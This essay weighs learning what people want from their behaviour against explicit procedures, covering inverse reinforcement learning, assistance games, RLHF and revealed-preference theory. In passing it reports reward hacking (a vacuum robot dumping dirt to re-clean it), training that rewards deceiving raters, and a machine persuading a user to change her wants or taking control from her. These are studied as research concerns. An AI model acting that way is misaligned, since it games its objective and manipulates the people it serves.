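# Should AI systems learn what people want from their behaviour or from explicit procedures?

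## The two approaches and the terms they use

An AI system that acts on people's behalf needs some account of what they want. Its designers can have it observe what people do and infer which wants would explain their behaviour, or they can give people formal ways to set standards for the system, contest its decisions and propose changes to its rules. Economists and philosophers have argued about the underlying question, how far choices show what people want, since the 1930s.

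Suppose an assistant manages a user's calendar. Over three months she receives twenty invitations to meetings after six in the evening and accepts them all, so the assistant starts offering her evenings to anyone who asks. Then she says that she does not want evening meetings, which contradicts what her acceptances suggested.

### How choices and words come apart

Her acceptances and her words may both accurately reflect what she wants. Each invitation lets her choose only between a meeting at seven and no meeting, because nobody has offered her two in the afternoon. If she likes afternoon meetings best but would rather attend in the evening than miss the meeting, she will accept every evening invitation and still be telling the truth when she says she does not want evening meetings. Her acceptances show that she prefers an evening meeting to none, while her preference for the afternoon appears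 only in what she says.

A person's choice can also depend on what else is on offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes Erna, a dinner guest who would like an apple but declines it because it is the last piece of fruit in the basket. If there were also an orange, she would take the apple. Anyone who saw only her refusal would conclude that she preferred nothing to an apple, when she was just being polite. Politeness may similarly affect how the user responds to an invitation from her manager.

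She may also have hardly chosen at all. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists circumstances in which choices are a poor guide to a person's real interests, and the first is passive acceptance of a default. Its evidence comes from four companies that changed how employees joined a retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% had joined six months after they were hired, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them unless they opted out. The employees' wishes about retirement probably didn't differ that much. If the user's calendar software accepts invitations unless she declines them, her twenty acceptances may show little more than that setting.

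A person's preference can also depend on when she expresses it. Beshears and colleagues work through the arithmetic for a person who gives half weight to everything that does not happen immediately. Their example is an investment, but the same numbers work for a meeting. Suppose an evening meeting takes 4 units of effort that night and brings her 6 units of benefit the next day. On Monday, when she answers an invitation for Thursday, both are in the future, so she counts −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1 and accepts. On Thursday evening, only the benefit gets half weight, so she counts −4 + ½ × 6 = −1 and wishes she had declined, although the meeting is the same. If she complains that night, her acceptance on Monday may well have been more far-sighted than her complaint.

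What the user says can also mislead. At one company in the same paper, two-thirds of the workers who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of these undersavers planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Economists have traditionally dismissed such reports as "cheap talk", because saying something requires no sacrifice, while accepting a meeting takes up an evening. The user may be describing the person she would like to be, or repeating what her team likes to hear about work and home. Beshears and colleagues would treat self-reports with caution but not discard them. They point out that a researcher can ask a diner four hours before dinner how many courses she plans to eat, but can observe her choices only at the restaurant.

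### Preferences, signals and reward functions

A *preference* is a ranking of options by how much a person wants them, which may differ from what she chooses. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice instead, without reference to mental states. On his definition, the user prefers accepting evening meetings to declining them because she accepts them. She has no separate preference for that choice to conflict with, so the scheduling case is not a puzzle. Critics of this view, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls mentalists, reply that a preference is a state of mind and a choice is an action, and that people have preferences between things they never get to choose between, such as winning one lottery prize rather than another.

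A *behavioural signal* is anything a person does that a system treats as evidence of a preference, such as a choice, a click or a rating. A *revealed preference* is one inferred from a person's choices, and a *stated preference* is one the person puts into words. According to *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, a study of how people choose between bundles of goods, neither can be observed directly, but only revealed preferences refer to actual choices.

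To act on signals, a system needs numbers. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the system tries to make large. Inferring the reward function that would explain observed behaviour is *inverse reward learning* (the technical literature calls it inverse reinforcement learning), and it needs an assumption about how wants lead to choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common one, Boltzmann rationality:

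P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, and E[U(c)] is its expected utility, meaning how good she can expect the result to be by her own standards. β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she picks the best option approaches 1.

Suppose β is 1 and the assistant is comparing two guesses about the user. The first is that accepting an evening meeting is worth 2 units more to her than declining, and the second is that it is worth 2 units less. She would accept about 88% of the time under the first guess and about 12% under the second, so each acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of the first by e², or roughly 7.4. Twenty acceptances multiply them by e⁴⁰, which is more than 10¹⁷. That leaves no practical doubt, provided that each acceptance was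 a separate and deliberate choice. If the software was accepting by default, the twenty acceptances are almost no evidence of what she wants, but the formula would still give the same odds.

### Standards and procedures

The reward function cannot represent why the user would rather be home by six. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticises preferences in general on the same grounds, because they rank options without including the reasons for the ranking. The user might have a child to put to bed, or she might think that a company should not take people's evenings. Her ranking could be identical in both cases, but the second reason affects how the assistant should treat her colleagues, and the first may not.

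A *standard* is a stated norm for how a system should act, which people can agree or disagree with. An example is "The assistant should not offer anyone's evenings without asking." A colleague in another time zone can object to that standard, but he can hardly object to someone's preference for being home. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards to replace preferences. In their view, an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms.

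Negotiation requires a process. An *explicit procedure* is a published process with stated steps through which people's input changes what a system does. These procedures differ in what they change.

An *input channel* is a procedure for contributing standards before the system makes its decisions. For example, before switching the assistant on, the user's employer might ask all staff which hours it may fill, and publish how their answers will shape its settings. A *right of review* entitles a person to have somebody reconsider a particular decision. If the user contests this Thursday's seven o'clock booking and a reviewer agrees with her, the booking is cancelled. But the rule behind it hasn't changed, so the assistant books her again the following week. To prevent that, she needs a *right of revision*, which entitles her to propose a change to the rule and get a ruling on the proposal.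 If she proposes that the assistant ask before offering any hour after six, and the company adopts the change, it will also apply to her colleagues, including any who preferred the old rule.

Many ways of consulting people are not explicit procedures in this sense. Pressing a feedback button is just another behavioural signal if nobody has published what happens when someone presses it. Design research is not an explicit procedure either, however carefully the researchers listen. In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Liao and Muller (2019) described two established routes to machines that respect human values: encoding values from the top down, or learning them from the bottom up by observing human actions. They wrote that most researchers on the top-down route had left the choice of values to ethical theories such as utilitarianism. They proposed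 asking the people concerned, and had volunteers finish a story about parents ordering a robot nanny. The stories give designers material to analyse, but the volunteers are not told how what they wrote would affect what a robot nanny does.

### The claim under dispute

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the best-known case for learning from behaviour in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and he restates its three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The first two are that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, and that it should begin uncertain about what those preferences are. The third, which is the one in dispute, is that the "ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." He also offers a formal model, the assistance game, in which a machine and a person share one reward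 function that only the person knows.

Russell uses "behaviour" broadly to mean any choice between options, and speaking up is arguably such a choice. Whether a formal objection is only more behaviour for a machine to learn from is a separate dispute. Even setting that dispute aside, the third principle is hard to apply. Rohin Shah, who summarised the book for his Alignment Newsletter, illustrates the commercial demand for preference learning by saying he would pay a lot of money for a scheduling assistant that accurately learned his preferences for meeting times. But he also observes that people are nearly always in the middle of some deeply nested plan, and that many of the things they could do never occur to them. The user may have accepted half her evening meetings while clearing her inbox at the end of the day, without comparing any options.

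In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how often researchers assume that preferences, inferred from choices, can stand for what people value. They started from four heavily cited papers on learning from human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 in which values are a central concern. Two annotators read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither define nor describe values, and 82% use preferences in place of values. Only 9% treat principles as the basis of values, and 87% use some form of utility maximisation. Typically, a rater picks one of two answers from a language model without giving a reason. In some of the papers, the rater is also a language model.

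These percentages are less reliable than they look. On whether a paper treats values as revealed preferences or as prescribed principles, the annotators agreed 85.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47 (kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). On whether a paper defines values at all, agreement fell to 75.1% and kappa to 0.22, so the 79% is less reliable than the 82%. Two of the figures are also inconsistent. According to the review, 29 papers gave the number of their human raters, and 77% of the papers with human raters gave no number. Even if all 94 papers had used human raters, the second figure would leave only about 22 that gave one.

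The review's choice of papers matters more. It sampled papers that cite the founding work on training from human preferences, which will tend to train on human preferences themselves, and Smart and colleagues do not claim that it is complete. They also took the critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues as one of their starting points, so the two works are not independent evidence. The review is good evidence that the assumption dominates one large and influential line of research up to 2024, but it cannot show how common the assumption is in AI research as a whole, still less in the products that companies sell.

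### Accuracy and having a say

The source that gives the more accurate account of what the user wants may not be the one that gives her a say in what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant read her calendar so well that it offered only those evenings she would later be glad to have given up. Its account of what she wants would be accurate, but she would have no say, because she could not overrule it when it got something wrong or when she simply wanted to decide for herself. Suppose instead that the company holds a vote and the staff ban all meetings after six. The staff have had a say, but the ban may serve this user badly, because she would rather meet at seven than miss the meeting.

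Accuracy and having a say also require different evidence. To judge accuracy, a researcher has to compare the system's account of what the user wants with some better measure of it, which is difficult when her choices and her words are the only measures available. To judge whether she has a say, the researcher checks who received her input and whether the assistant then did anything differently.

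## Russell's proposal: a machine that learns from behaviour

Russell's third principle rests on inverse reinforcement learning, which he had worked on since the late 1990s. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds the behaviour that earns the most reward, while the inverse method starts with behaviour and infers the reward function. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is the best possible for the person's purposes. Ng and Russell had in mind using the method to teach machines skills by example and to work out what natural systems are maximising. They noted that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and suggested choosing one that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

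The method suits tasks that people do well but find hard to describe. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example. A good driver trades speed against safety and comfort, but she would struggle to write down how many seconds a smoother ride is worth. The algorithm assumes that she is maximising a weighted sum of known features, and it learns to drive from her behaviour.

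### One traveller, two hypotheses

Suppose a machine wants to know whether a traveller prefers the fast road or the scenic one. Under hypothesis 1, the fast road is worth 2 units to her and the scenic road 0. Under hypothesis 2, the values are the other way round. The machine starts with a probability of 0.5 on each. It uses the exponential choice rule from the calendar example, again with β = 1, so it expects her to take the fast road with probability 0.88 under hypothesis 1 and 0.12 under hypothesis 2. She takes it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hypothesis 1 rises to

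(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

After a second fast trip, the probability is 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98. If she then takes the scenic road once, it falls back to 0.88.

These numbers depend heavily on β. If the machine assumed β = 0.1, which means that she chooses almost at random, the first fast trip would raise the probability only to 0.55. Motives can also be hard to separate. If the fast road is also the cheap one, taking it is evidence both that she wants to save time and that she wants to save money. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) simulated route choices on a network inspired by Shanghai's roads and found that correlations between values made it harder to learn how much weight an agent gave to each.

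### Why the person teaches and the machine asks

Learning a reward function does not settle what a machine should do with it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) points out that people's behaviour in the morning often shows a desire for coffee, and that a robot which learns this should aim to get the person coffee, not to get coffee for itself. The paper also notes that inverse reward learning assumes the person acts efficiently while the machine watches. Efficient coffee-making is a poor lesson because it does not show where the spare coffee is, or what to do if someone has left the pot on the heating plate.

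Their solution was the assistance game, in which a person and a robot act in the same world. Only the person observes θ, a parameter that fixes the reward function, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible values. At each step, both see the world's state, s, and choose actions a_H and a_R. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and each sees what the other did. They try to maximise the total expected reward, with later rewards counting for less.

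Because the reward is shared, the person can gain by teaching the robot, even if that means choosing a lower reward on her own turn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a game about making paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would take two staples as a sign that she much prefers staples, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution to this game, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

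The machine can gain by asking. Suppose the traveller's machine has to book a road for her and can first ask which she prefers. Assume she answers truthfully, so the machine always earns 2 if it asks.

| Trips observed | Probability of hypothesis 1 | Expected reward without asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One fast | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| Two fast | 0.98 | 1.96 | 0.04 |

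If answering the question causes her 0.1 units of annoyance, the machine should ask before the first or second trip and stop asking after that. Nobody has to program it specifically to ask questions. In a companion model, the off-switch game, the same uncertainty can lead a machine to let people turn it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in a simulation with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. One simulated demonstrator went straight to the highest reward on a grid, while another chose a path that would inform the robot, for instance by visiting two areas of high reward instead of one. The robot did better with the second demonstrator on all three measures. It did best when it assumed a moderate β. With a very low β it learned nothing from the demonstration, and with a very high β it expected many different reward functions to produce the same path.

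No people took part in that experiment, and the theory asks a lot of them. The optimal solution treats the person and the robot as if someone had programmed both with a joint plan, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". If the two do not understand each other's strategy, even a perfectly rational person can fail to get through. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give the example of a robot that helps someone build one of two four-block shapes. Two blocks are in place. For the shape she wants, the next block must go at the side. For the other shape, the side and the top are equally good. The robot starts with a probability of only ¼ on the shape she wants, and she puts the block at the side. Since she would always do this if she wanted the first shape and would do it half the time if she wanted the second, the probability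 rises to

(¼ × 1) / (¼ × 1 + ¾ × ½) = 0.4

The robot still favours the wrong shape and completes it, and she had no better move.

A robot that assumes she is considering what it will infer would read the same move differently. She could have shown that she wanted the other shape by building upwards, so the robot would take the block at the side to mean that she doesn't want it. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning is enough to reach an optimal strategy. The risk is that the person isn't trying to teach the robot. Someone who wanted the other shape but put her block at the side without thinking would get the wrong one. Lazarski and Fisac reply that such a robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result.

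### The case for behaviour

The best argument for Russell's third principle is that people often cannot say what they want, or say it wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The designer knew what a clean floor was, and would never have dumped the dirt back out when sweeping it herself.

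Behaviour is also available from nearly everyone. Only people with the time and inclination respond to a consultation, but everyone who uses a calendar accepts and declines invitations. A machine that learns from these choices has at least some evidence about employees who never fill in surveys.

Choosing usually means giving something up, whereas the workers in Beshears and colleagues' survey gave up nothing by saying they would save more. Yet this argument for relying on choices is weaker inside Russell's model than outside it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the assistance game as a signalling game with cheap talk, in which the receiver of the message aims to maximise the sender's utility. A person has no reason to mislead such an assistant, so her words may be as informative as her choices. She may still be wrong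 about herself, as the workers were about their saving. People again have a reason to exaggerate when one assistant serves several people who want different things, such as colleagues competing for the same meeting slot.

Russell also thinks that learning from behaviour avoids the question of whose values to put into the machine. Gardels had earlier pointed out that people have never agreed on one conception of the good life, and *Human-Compatible AI*, his piece for the magazine *Noema*, includes Russell's reply. Russell said that nobody he knew in the field was planning to install a single universal set of values. By "value" he means what economists call utility, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise", and he prefers the word "preferences". He wants machines to learn to predict "for each person, which life that person would prefer", and to treat the predictions as highly uncertain.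 That would take billions of separate models, which he considers feasible because Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles.

For decisions that affect many people, Russell suggests considering a simple utilitarian machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. A decision that affected only Americans would then follow American preferences. One that affected both Americans and Chinese people would need trade-offs, just as it would if the United Nations or Microsoft were deciding. This answers the charge that Russell wants to install his own values, but somebody still has to choose the rule of adding up utilities, and the rule needs a common scale for comparing different people's wants. People may also not buy such a machine. According to Rohin's summary, *Human Compatible* concedes that a strictly utilitarian assistant would leave its buyer and go to Somalia,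 where people need it more. An assistant loyal only to its owner has the opposite fault. If its owner, Harriet, were running late for a meeting with Ivan, it might arrange for Ivan to be even later.

The last advantage is that a machine can keep revising its estimates, whereas a written rule stays the same until somebody changes it. How quickly the estimates change depends on the model. In the 2016 game, θ is fixed. If the traveller takes the fast road twenty times, then retires and comes to prefer the scenic one, each scenic trip cancels one fast trip, so the machine needs twenty scenic trips to return to even odds. The book's advice, as Rohin reports it, is never to give any hypothesis a probability of zero. That makes recovery possible, though it may still be slow.

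### Behaviour that nobody should copy

Under Russell's proposal, a machine would not copy people when they lie, bully or drive too close to the car in front, because it uses their behaviour to predict what they prefer. In the same way, the coffee robot learns to fetch coffee without wanting any itself. If a driver tailgates when he is late, the machine should learn that he wants to arrive on time. A scheduling assistant could then help him leave earlier.

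This assumes that the machine can separate what he wants from how he tries to get it. The exponential choice rule allows for mistakes, but only random ones, so if he tailgates every morning, the machine will infer that he likes tailgating. To infer instead that tailgating is a mistake, the machine needs a theory of how people go wrong, which his driving record alone does not provide.

It also assumes that the preference is one the machine should satisfy. Suppose he tailgates because he enjoys frightening people. Predicting that preference correctly does not tell the machine whether to satisfy it. In a utilitarian sum, the other drivers' fear would count against his enjoyment and would probably outweigh it. For the worst cases, however, Russell appeals to a right instead of the sum. In his reply to Gardels, he imagines a person whose deeply held religious belief requires killing someone, and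 says that the victim's right to life wins "every time". That right is a standard that holds however strong the preferences against it. Russell presents it as something that "we'd say", and does not suggest that a machine would have to discover it by watching people.

### Training on human comparisons

The best-known method related to inverse reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of turning language models into assistants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, describes three processes that run in a loop. The system acts and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward under the reward function learned so far. People compare two short stretches of its behaviour and say which they prefer. A learning algorithm then fits the reward function to their preferences. With a language model, people usually compare two answers to the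 same request.

The link between a rater's choice and the reward is normally the traveller's choice rule applied to two options:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(β × r(A)) / [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))]

Here r(A) is the reward for answer A. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe some methods of this kind as an alternative to classical inverse reward learning, because these methods recover a reward function from comparisons instead of demonstrations.

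RLHF leaves out much of the assistance game, though. The rater judges answers from outside the interaction, often to somebody else's question, and does not have to live with the result. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) add that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, which rewards deception. They also argue that training a model to give single answers that rate highly discourages it from asking what the user meant. RLHF therefore keeps Russell's third principle but does little to implement his second, that a machine should be uncertain about what people want.

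### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. Most games still had about ten possible reward functions or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues, again including Russell, built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward functions.

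Their game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person sees a blueprint of a house and the assistant does not. Both gain a point for each block that either one correctly places or removes, and both lose a point for each mistake. A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search procedure, adapted from the AlphaZero program for chess and Go, uses those predictions to try out possible sequences of moves before the assistant acts.

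Laidlaw and colleagues compared it to an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, first with a simulated builder and then with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone and with each of three assistants.

| Assistant | Blocks placed or removed by the simulated builder | Share of the house built by the assistant in simulation | Helpfulness rated by participants (1 to 5) |
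|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained by imitation | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

The participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others.

This is the best evidence so far that a machine can play an assistance game usefully with real people, but it covers a narrow kind of wanting. The experimenters gave every participant a finished blueprint, so the assistant had to infer a definite goal that the participant could see. It did not have to help anyone who was undecided or wanted two incompatible things. The study also does not show that assistance games beat RLHF, because the imitation-trained assistant corresponds only to the first stage of RLHF. Laidlaw and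 colleagues did not run the full method because it does not fit the game easily.

Their results also count against the rule that people choose actions in proportion to the exponential of their reward. To train the assistant, they needed a model of how people build. They tried eight and scored each by cross-entropy, which is lower when a model predicts people's actions better. A model that approximates the exponential rule scored 12.23 on people building alone. One that imitated recorded players scored 1.89, and one that combined imitation with planning scored 1.98. Assistants trained with the two purely reward-based models did worst, and the assistant that participants worked with was trained with the combined model. The recordings came from only five people in 18 sessions, but the models that used them predicted behaviour far better than the one based on the exponential rule.

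### From Minecraft to language

Laidlaw and colleagues hoped that assistance games would eventually replace RLHF for language models. In August 2025, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* noted that nobody had yet applied assistance games to agents built on modern language models. It extended the framework to goals that change during a conversation and that people express in their own words. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses an assistance game to decide when such an agent should ask for clarification, as in the example of the traveller's table. Its benchmark uses simulated users, although the assistant's model of the user is designed to differ from the simulator.

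*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, gives a mathematical guarantee for a person and an assistant who play many rounds together, even if the person's preference differs from round to round. Over enough rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. The guarantee holds only if the person also follows a prescribed learning algorithm and the assistant sees after every round how much reward the two of them earned. Each round's preference must also be fixed before play begins, so the result does not cover an assistant whose actions change what people want.

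In practice, many assistants learn from simpler behaviour, which is whether the user accepts or rejects a change they propose. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, add the effort of checking a proposal to the choice rule. In their illustration, a change of size d improves the user's work by d but costs her 0.5 × d² in effort to evaluate. She accepts a change of size 1 with probability 0.62 and a change of size 3 with probability only 0.18, although the larger change would improve her work three times as much. An assistant that ignored the effort of checking could take her rejection of the larger change as evidence that she disliked it. In simulations, an assistant that allowed for this effort did better than one that ignored it when checking was the main obstacle.

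## Why the same behaviour fits opposite preferences

After two fast trips, the machine in the traveller example was 98% sure that she preferred the fast road. It learned so quickly because it assumed β = 1, which means that she usually takes the road she likes better. Suppose it now considers another explanation, a traveller with β = −1, who usually takes the road she likes less. This traveller values the scenic road at 2 units and the fast road at 0. The probability that she takes the fast road is

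exp(−1 × 0) / [exp(−1 × 0) + exp(−1 × 2)] = 1 / (1 + 0.135) = 0.88

A traveller who wants speed and chooses well takes the fast road with the same probability as one who wants scenery and chooses badly. Every trip is therefore equally likely under either explanation, and a machine that starts with even odds between them still has even odds after observing a thousand trips. Opening a third road would not help, because the formula contains β and the rewards only as a product, and changing the sign of both leaves that product unchanged. If the machine has to book a road for her, its expected reward is still 1, the same as before it observed any trips.

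Hardly anyone deliberately chooses the opposite of what they want. But a traveller who wants scenery would take the fast road if she had mixed up the two roads, and she might also take it if her navigation software chose it by default.

### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the problem a general form. A person has a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which is their word for whatever turns her wants into actions, including her reasoning, her biases and her lapses. Together they produce her policy, π, a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

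p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to split it into its two parts to recover R, but many different pairs produce the same π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows π perfectly, so the difficulty doesn't come from a lack of data.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reward learning. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, is harmless because it doesn't change how a person ranks her options. Several reward functions may also fit what she does in one environment, but if she is perfectly rational, watching her in enough different environments removes that ambiguity. It may not help if nobody knows how rational she is.

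Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy is enough to prove this. A person with such a planner would behave as observed whatever they wanted.

In a more lifelike example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. She holds a full house. Bob can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and judged from his confidence that he had the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand. Alice is rational in both cases but estimates Bob's hand differently,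 and in this model the estimate is part of the planner.

Not knowing the reward function can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible. In the traveller example, the largest loss is 2, from booking the road she dislikes. A machine that tosses a coin loses 1 on average whichever road she likes. A machine that favours one road loses more than 1 on average if she prefers the other.

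### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

The obvious reply is that some of these explanations are implausible. Scientists also find that countless theories fit their data, and they prefer the simple ones. If a traveller takes the fast road, it seems simpler to suppose that she wants speed than that she wants scenery and acts against that preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann tested this reply using Kolmogorov complexity, a very general measure of simplicity. It is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. If a planner and reward function fit a person's policy, applying the planner to the reward function produces that policy. The pair must therefore contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code are enough to build absurd pairs from the policy, and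 these are almost as simple as any pair that fits can be.

| What the person wants | How she chooses | What a helpful machine would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; every outcome is worth 0 | She follows her policy whatever she wants | It makes no difference what happens to her |
| To do, at each moment, exactly what she does | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She never makes a mistake |
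| To avoid, at each moment, exactly what she does | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Everything she does is a mistake |
| The opposite of what she really wants | She plans as she really does, but as if her wants had the opposite sign | Her worst outcome is her best one |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the pairs in the first three rows are among the simplest that fit the behaviour. The pair in the last row is about as simple as the correct one, because two minus signs turn one into the other. The proof requires a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as negating a function are short. Somebody could design a language in which the correct pair is a single character and everything else is very long, but they would have to know the correct pair already.

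Pairs that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ slightly in length, and a small difference can matter. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves the probability for each extra bit of program, so a pair that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. But the correct pair isn't necessarily the shorter one. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list is no shorter than one that finds the smallest.

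Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. This would make the problem worse, because a preference for simplicity would then count heavily against the correct pair. A correct account of a person has to include how strong each of her biases is. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against relying on simplicity does not depend on it. Simplicity does not rule out the pair with the signs reversed, and a machine that cannot rule out that pair cannot tell the person's best outcome from her worst.

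The argument still fails if the measure of complexity includes running time, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone doesn't fix it either. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the first three rows, but probably not mixtures of them.

The choice of pair also affects how much a machine may interfere. Suppose a user gets 10 units from what she now wants, and a machine could persuade her to want something easier to supply. The machine assigns a probability of 0.05 to the new want being what she truly wants in her new state, in which case she would get 100 units. Otherwise her old wants still count, and she would get 6. The expected total is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7, so persuading her looks worthwhile. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can happen even when the user is fully rational. If she is not,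 a machine that tries to serve her preferences has a further reason to "take control away from an irrational human".

### The dispute among economists

Economists had already described a case like the perverse traveller's. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine a person whose happiness can be measured exactly and who always acts to minimise it, perhaps because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. His choices are consistent, so an economist who assumed that he was maximising something would find a preference that explained them all, but it would be the opposite of his real one.

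The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which applies even when people make no mistakes. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he points out that if economists define preference by choice, and utility as a number that represents preference, then a single-minded egoist, a "raving altruist" and a class-conscious militant all count as maximising their own utility, as long as each chooses consistently. He illustrates the habit of mind behind these definitions with a question from his qualifying exam in English literature at Calcutta University, which asked candidates to compare the characters of Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and then say whom they would choose.

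Sen objects that the approach presumes "both too little and too much", an argument he had developed in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). It presumes too little because choices are not the only source of information about what people prefer. It presumes too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and the person's own welfare may be only one of them. Suppose the traveller likes the scenic road better but sensibly takes the fast one because she promised her sister she would be on time. A machine that inferred only that she likes speed would choose the fast road for her next holiday, when nobody is waiting for her.

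Defenders of revealed preference theory can answer that "preference" is a technical term, and that on Samuelson's definition the perverse traveller prefers the fast road. Critics usually object that nobody can read preferences from choices without knowing beliefs. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) repeats the example of Sam, who eats a full spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam prefers wasabi would make bad predictions about his next meal.

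*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists need to know some of what a person believes, but only to describe the options. If Sam's option is described as a spoonful of what he took to be avocado cream, his choice is no problem for the theory. According to Beck, Thoma requires such descriptions to fit the person's beliefs about what her options are and what they lead to, and to include any feature she perceives that would change her choice if she thought it was absent. Preference can then still be understood as a pattern in choices.

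Beck replies that the second condition reintroduces motives under another name. Sam may believe many things about the spoonful, including the colour of the bowl. The features that change his choice are the ones he cares about, so an economist has to find out what he cares about to list them. Another objection is that a preference cannot explain a choice if the preference is nothing more than the choice. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2020) answers this objection by rejecting the view of explanation behind it.

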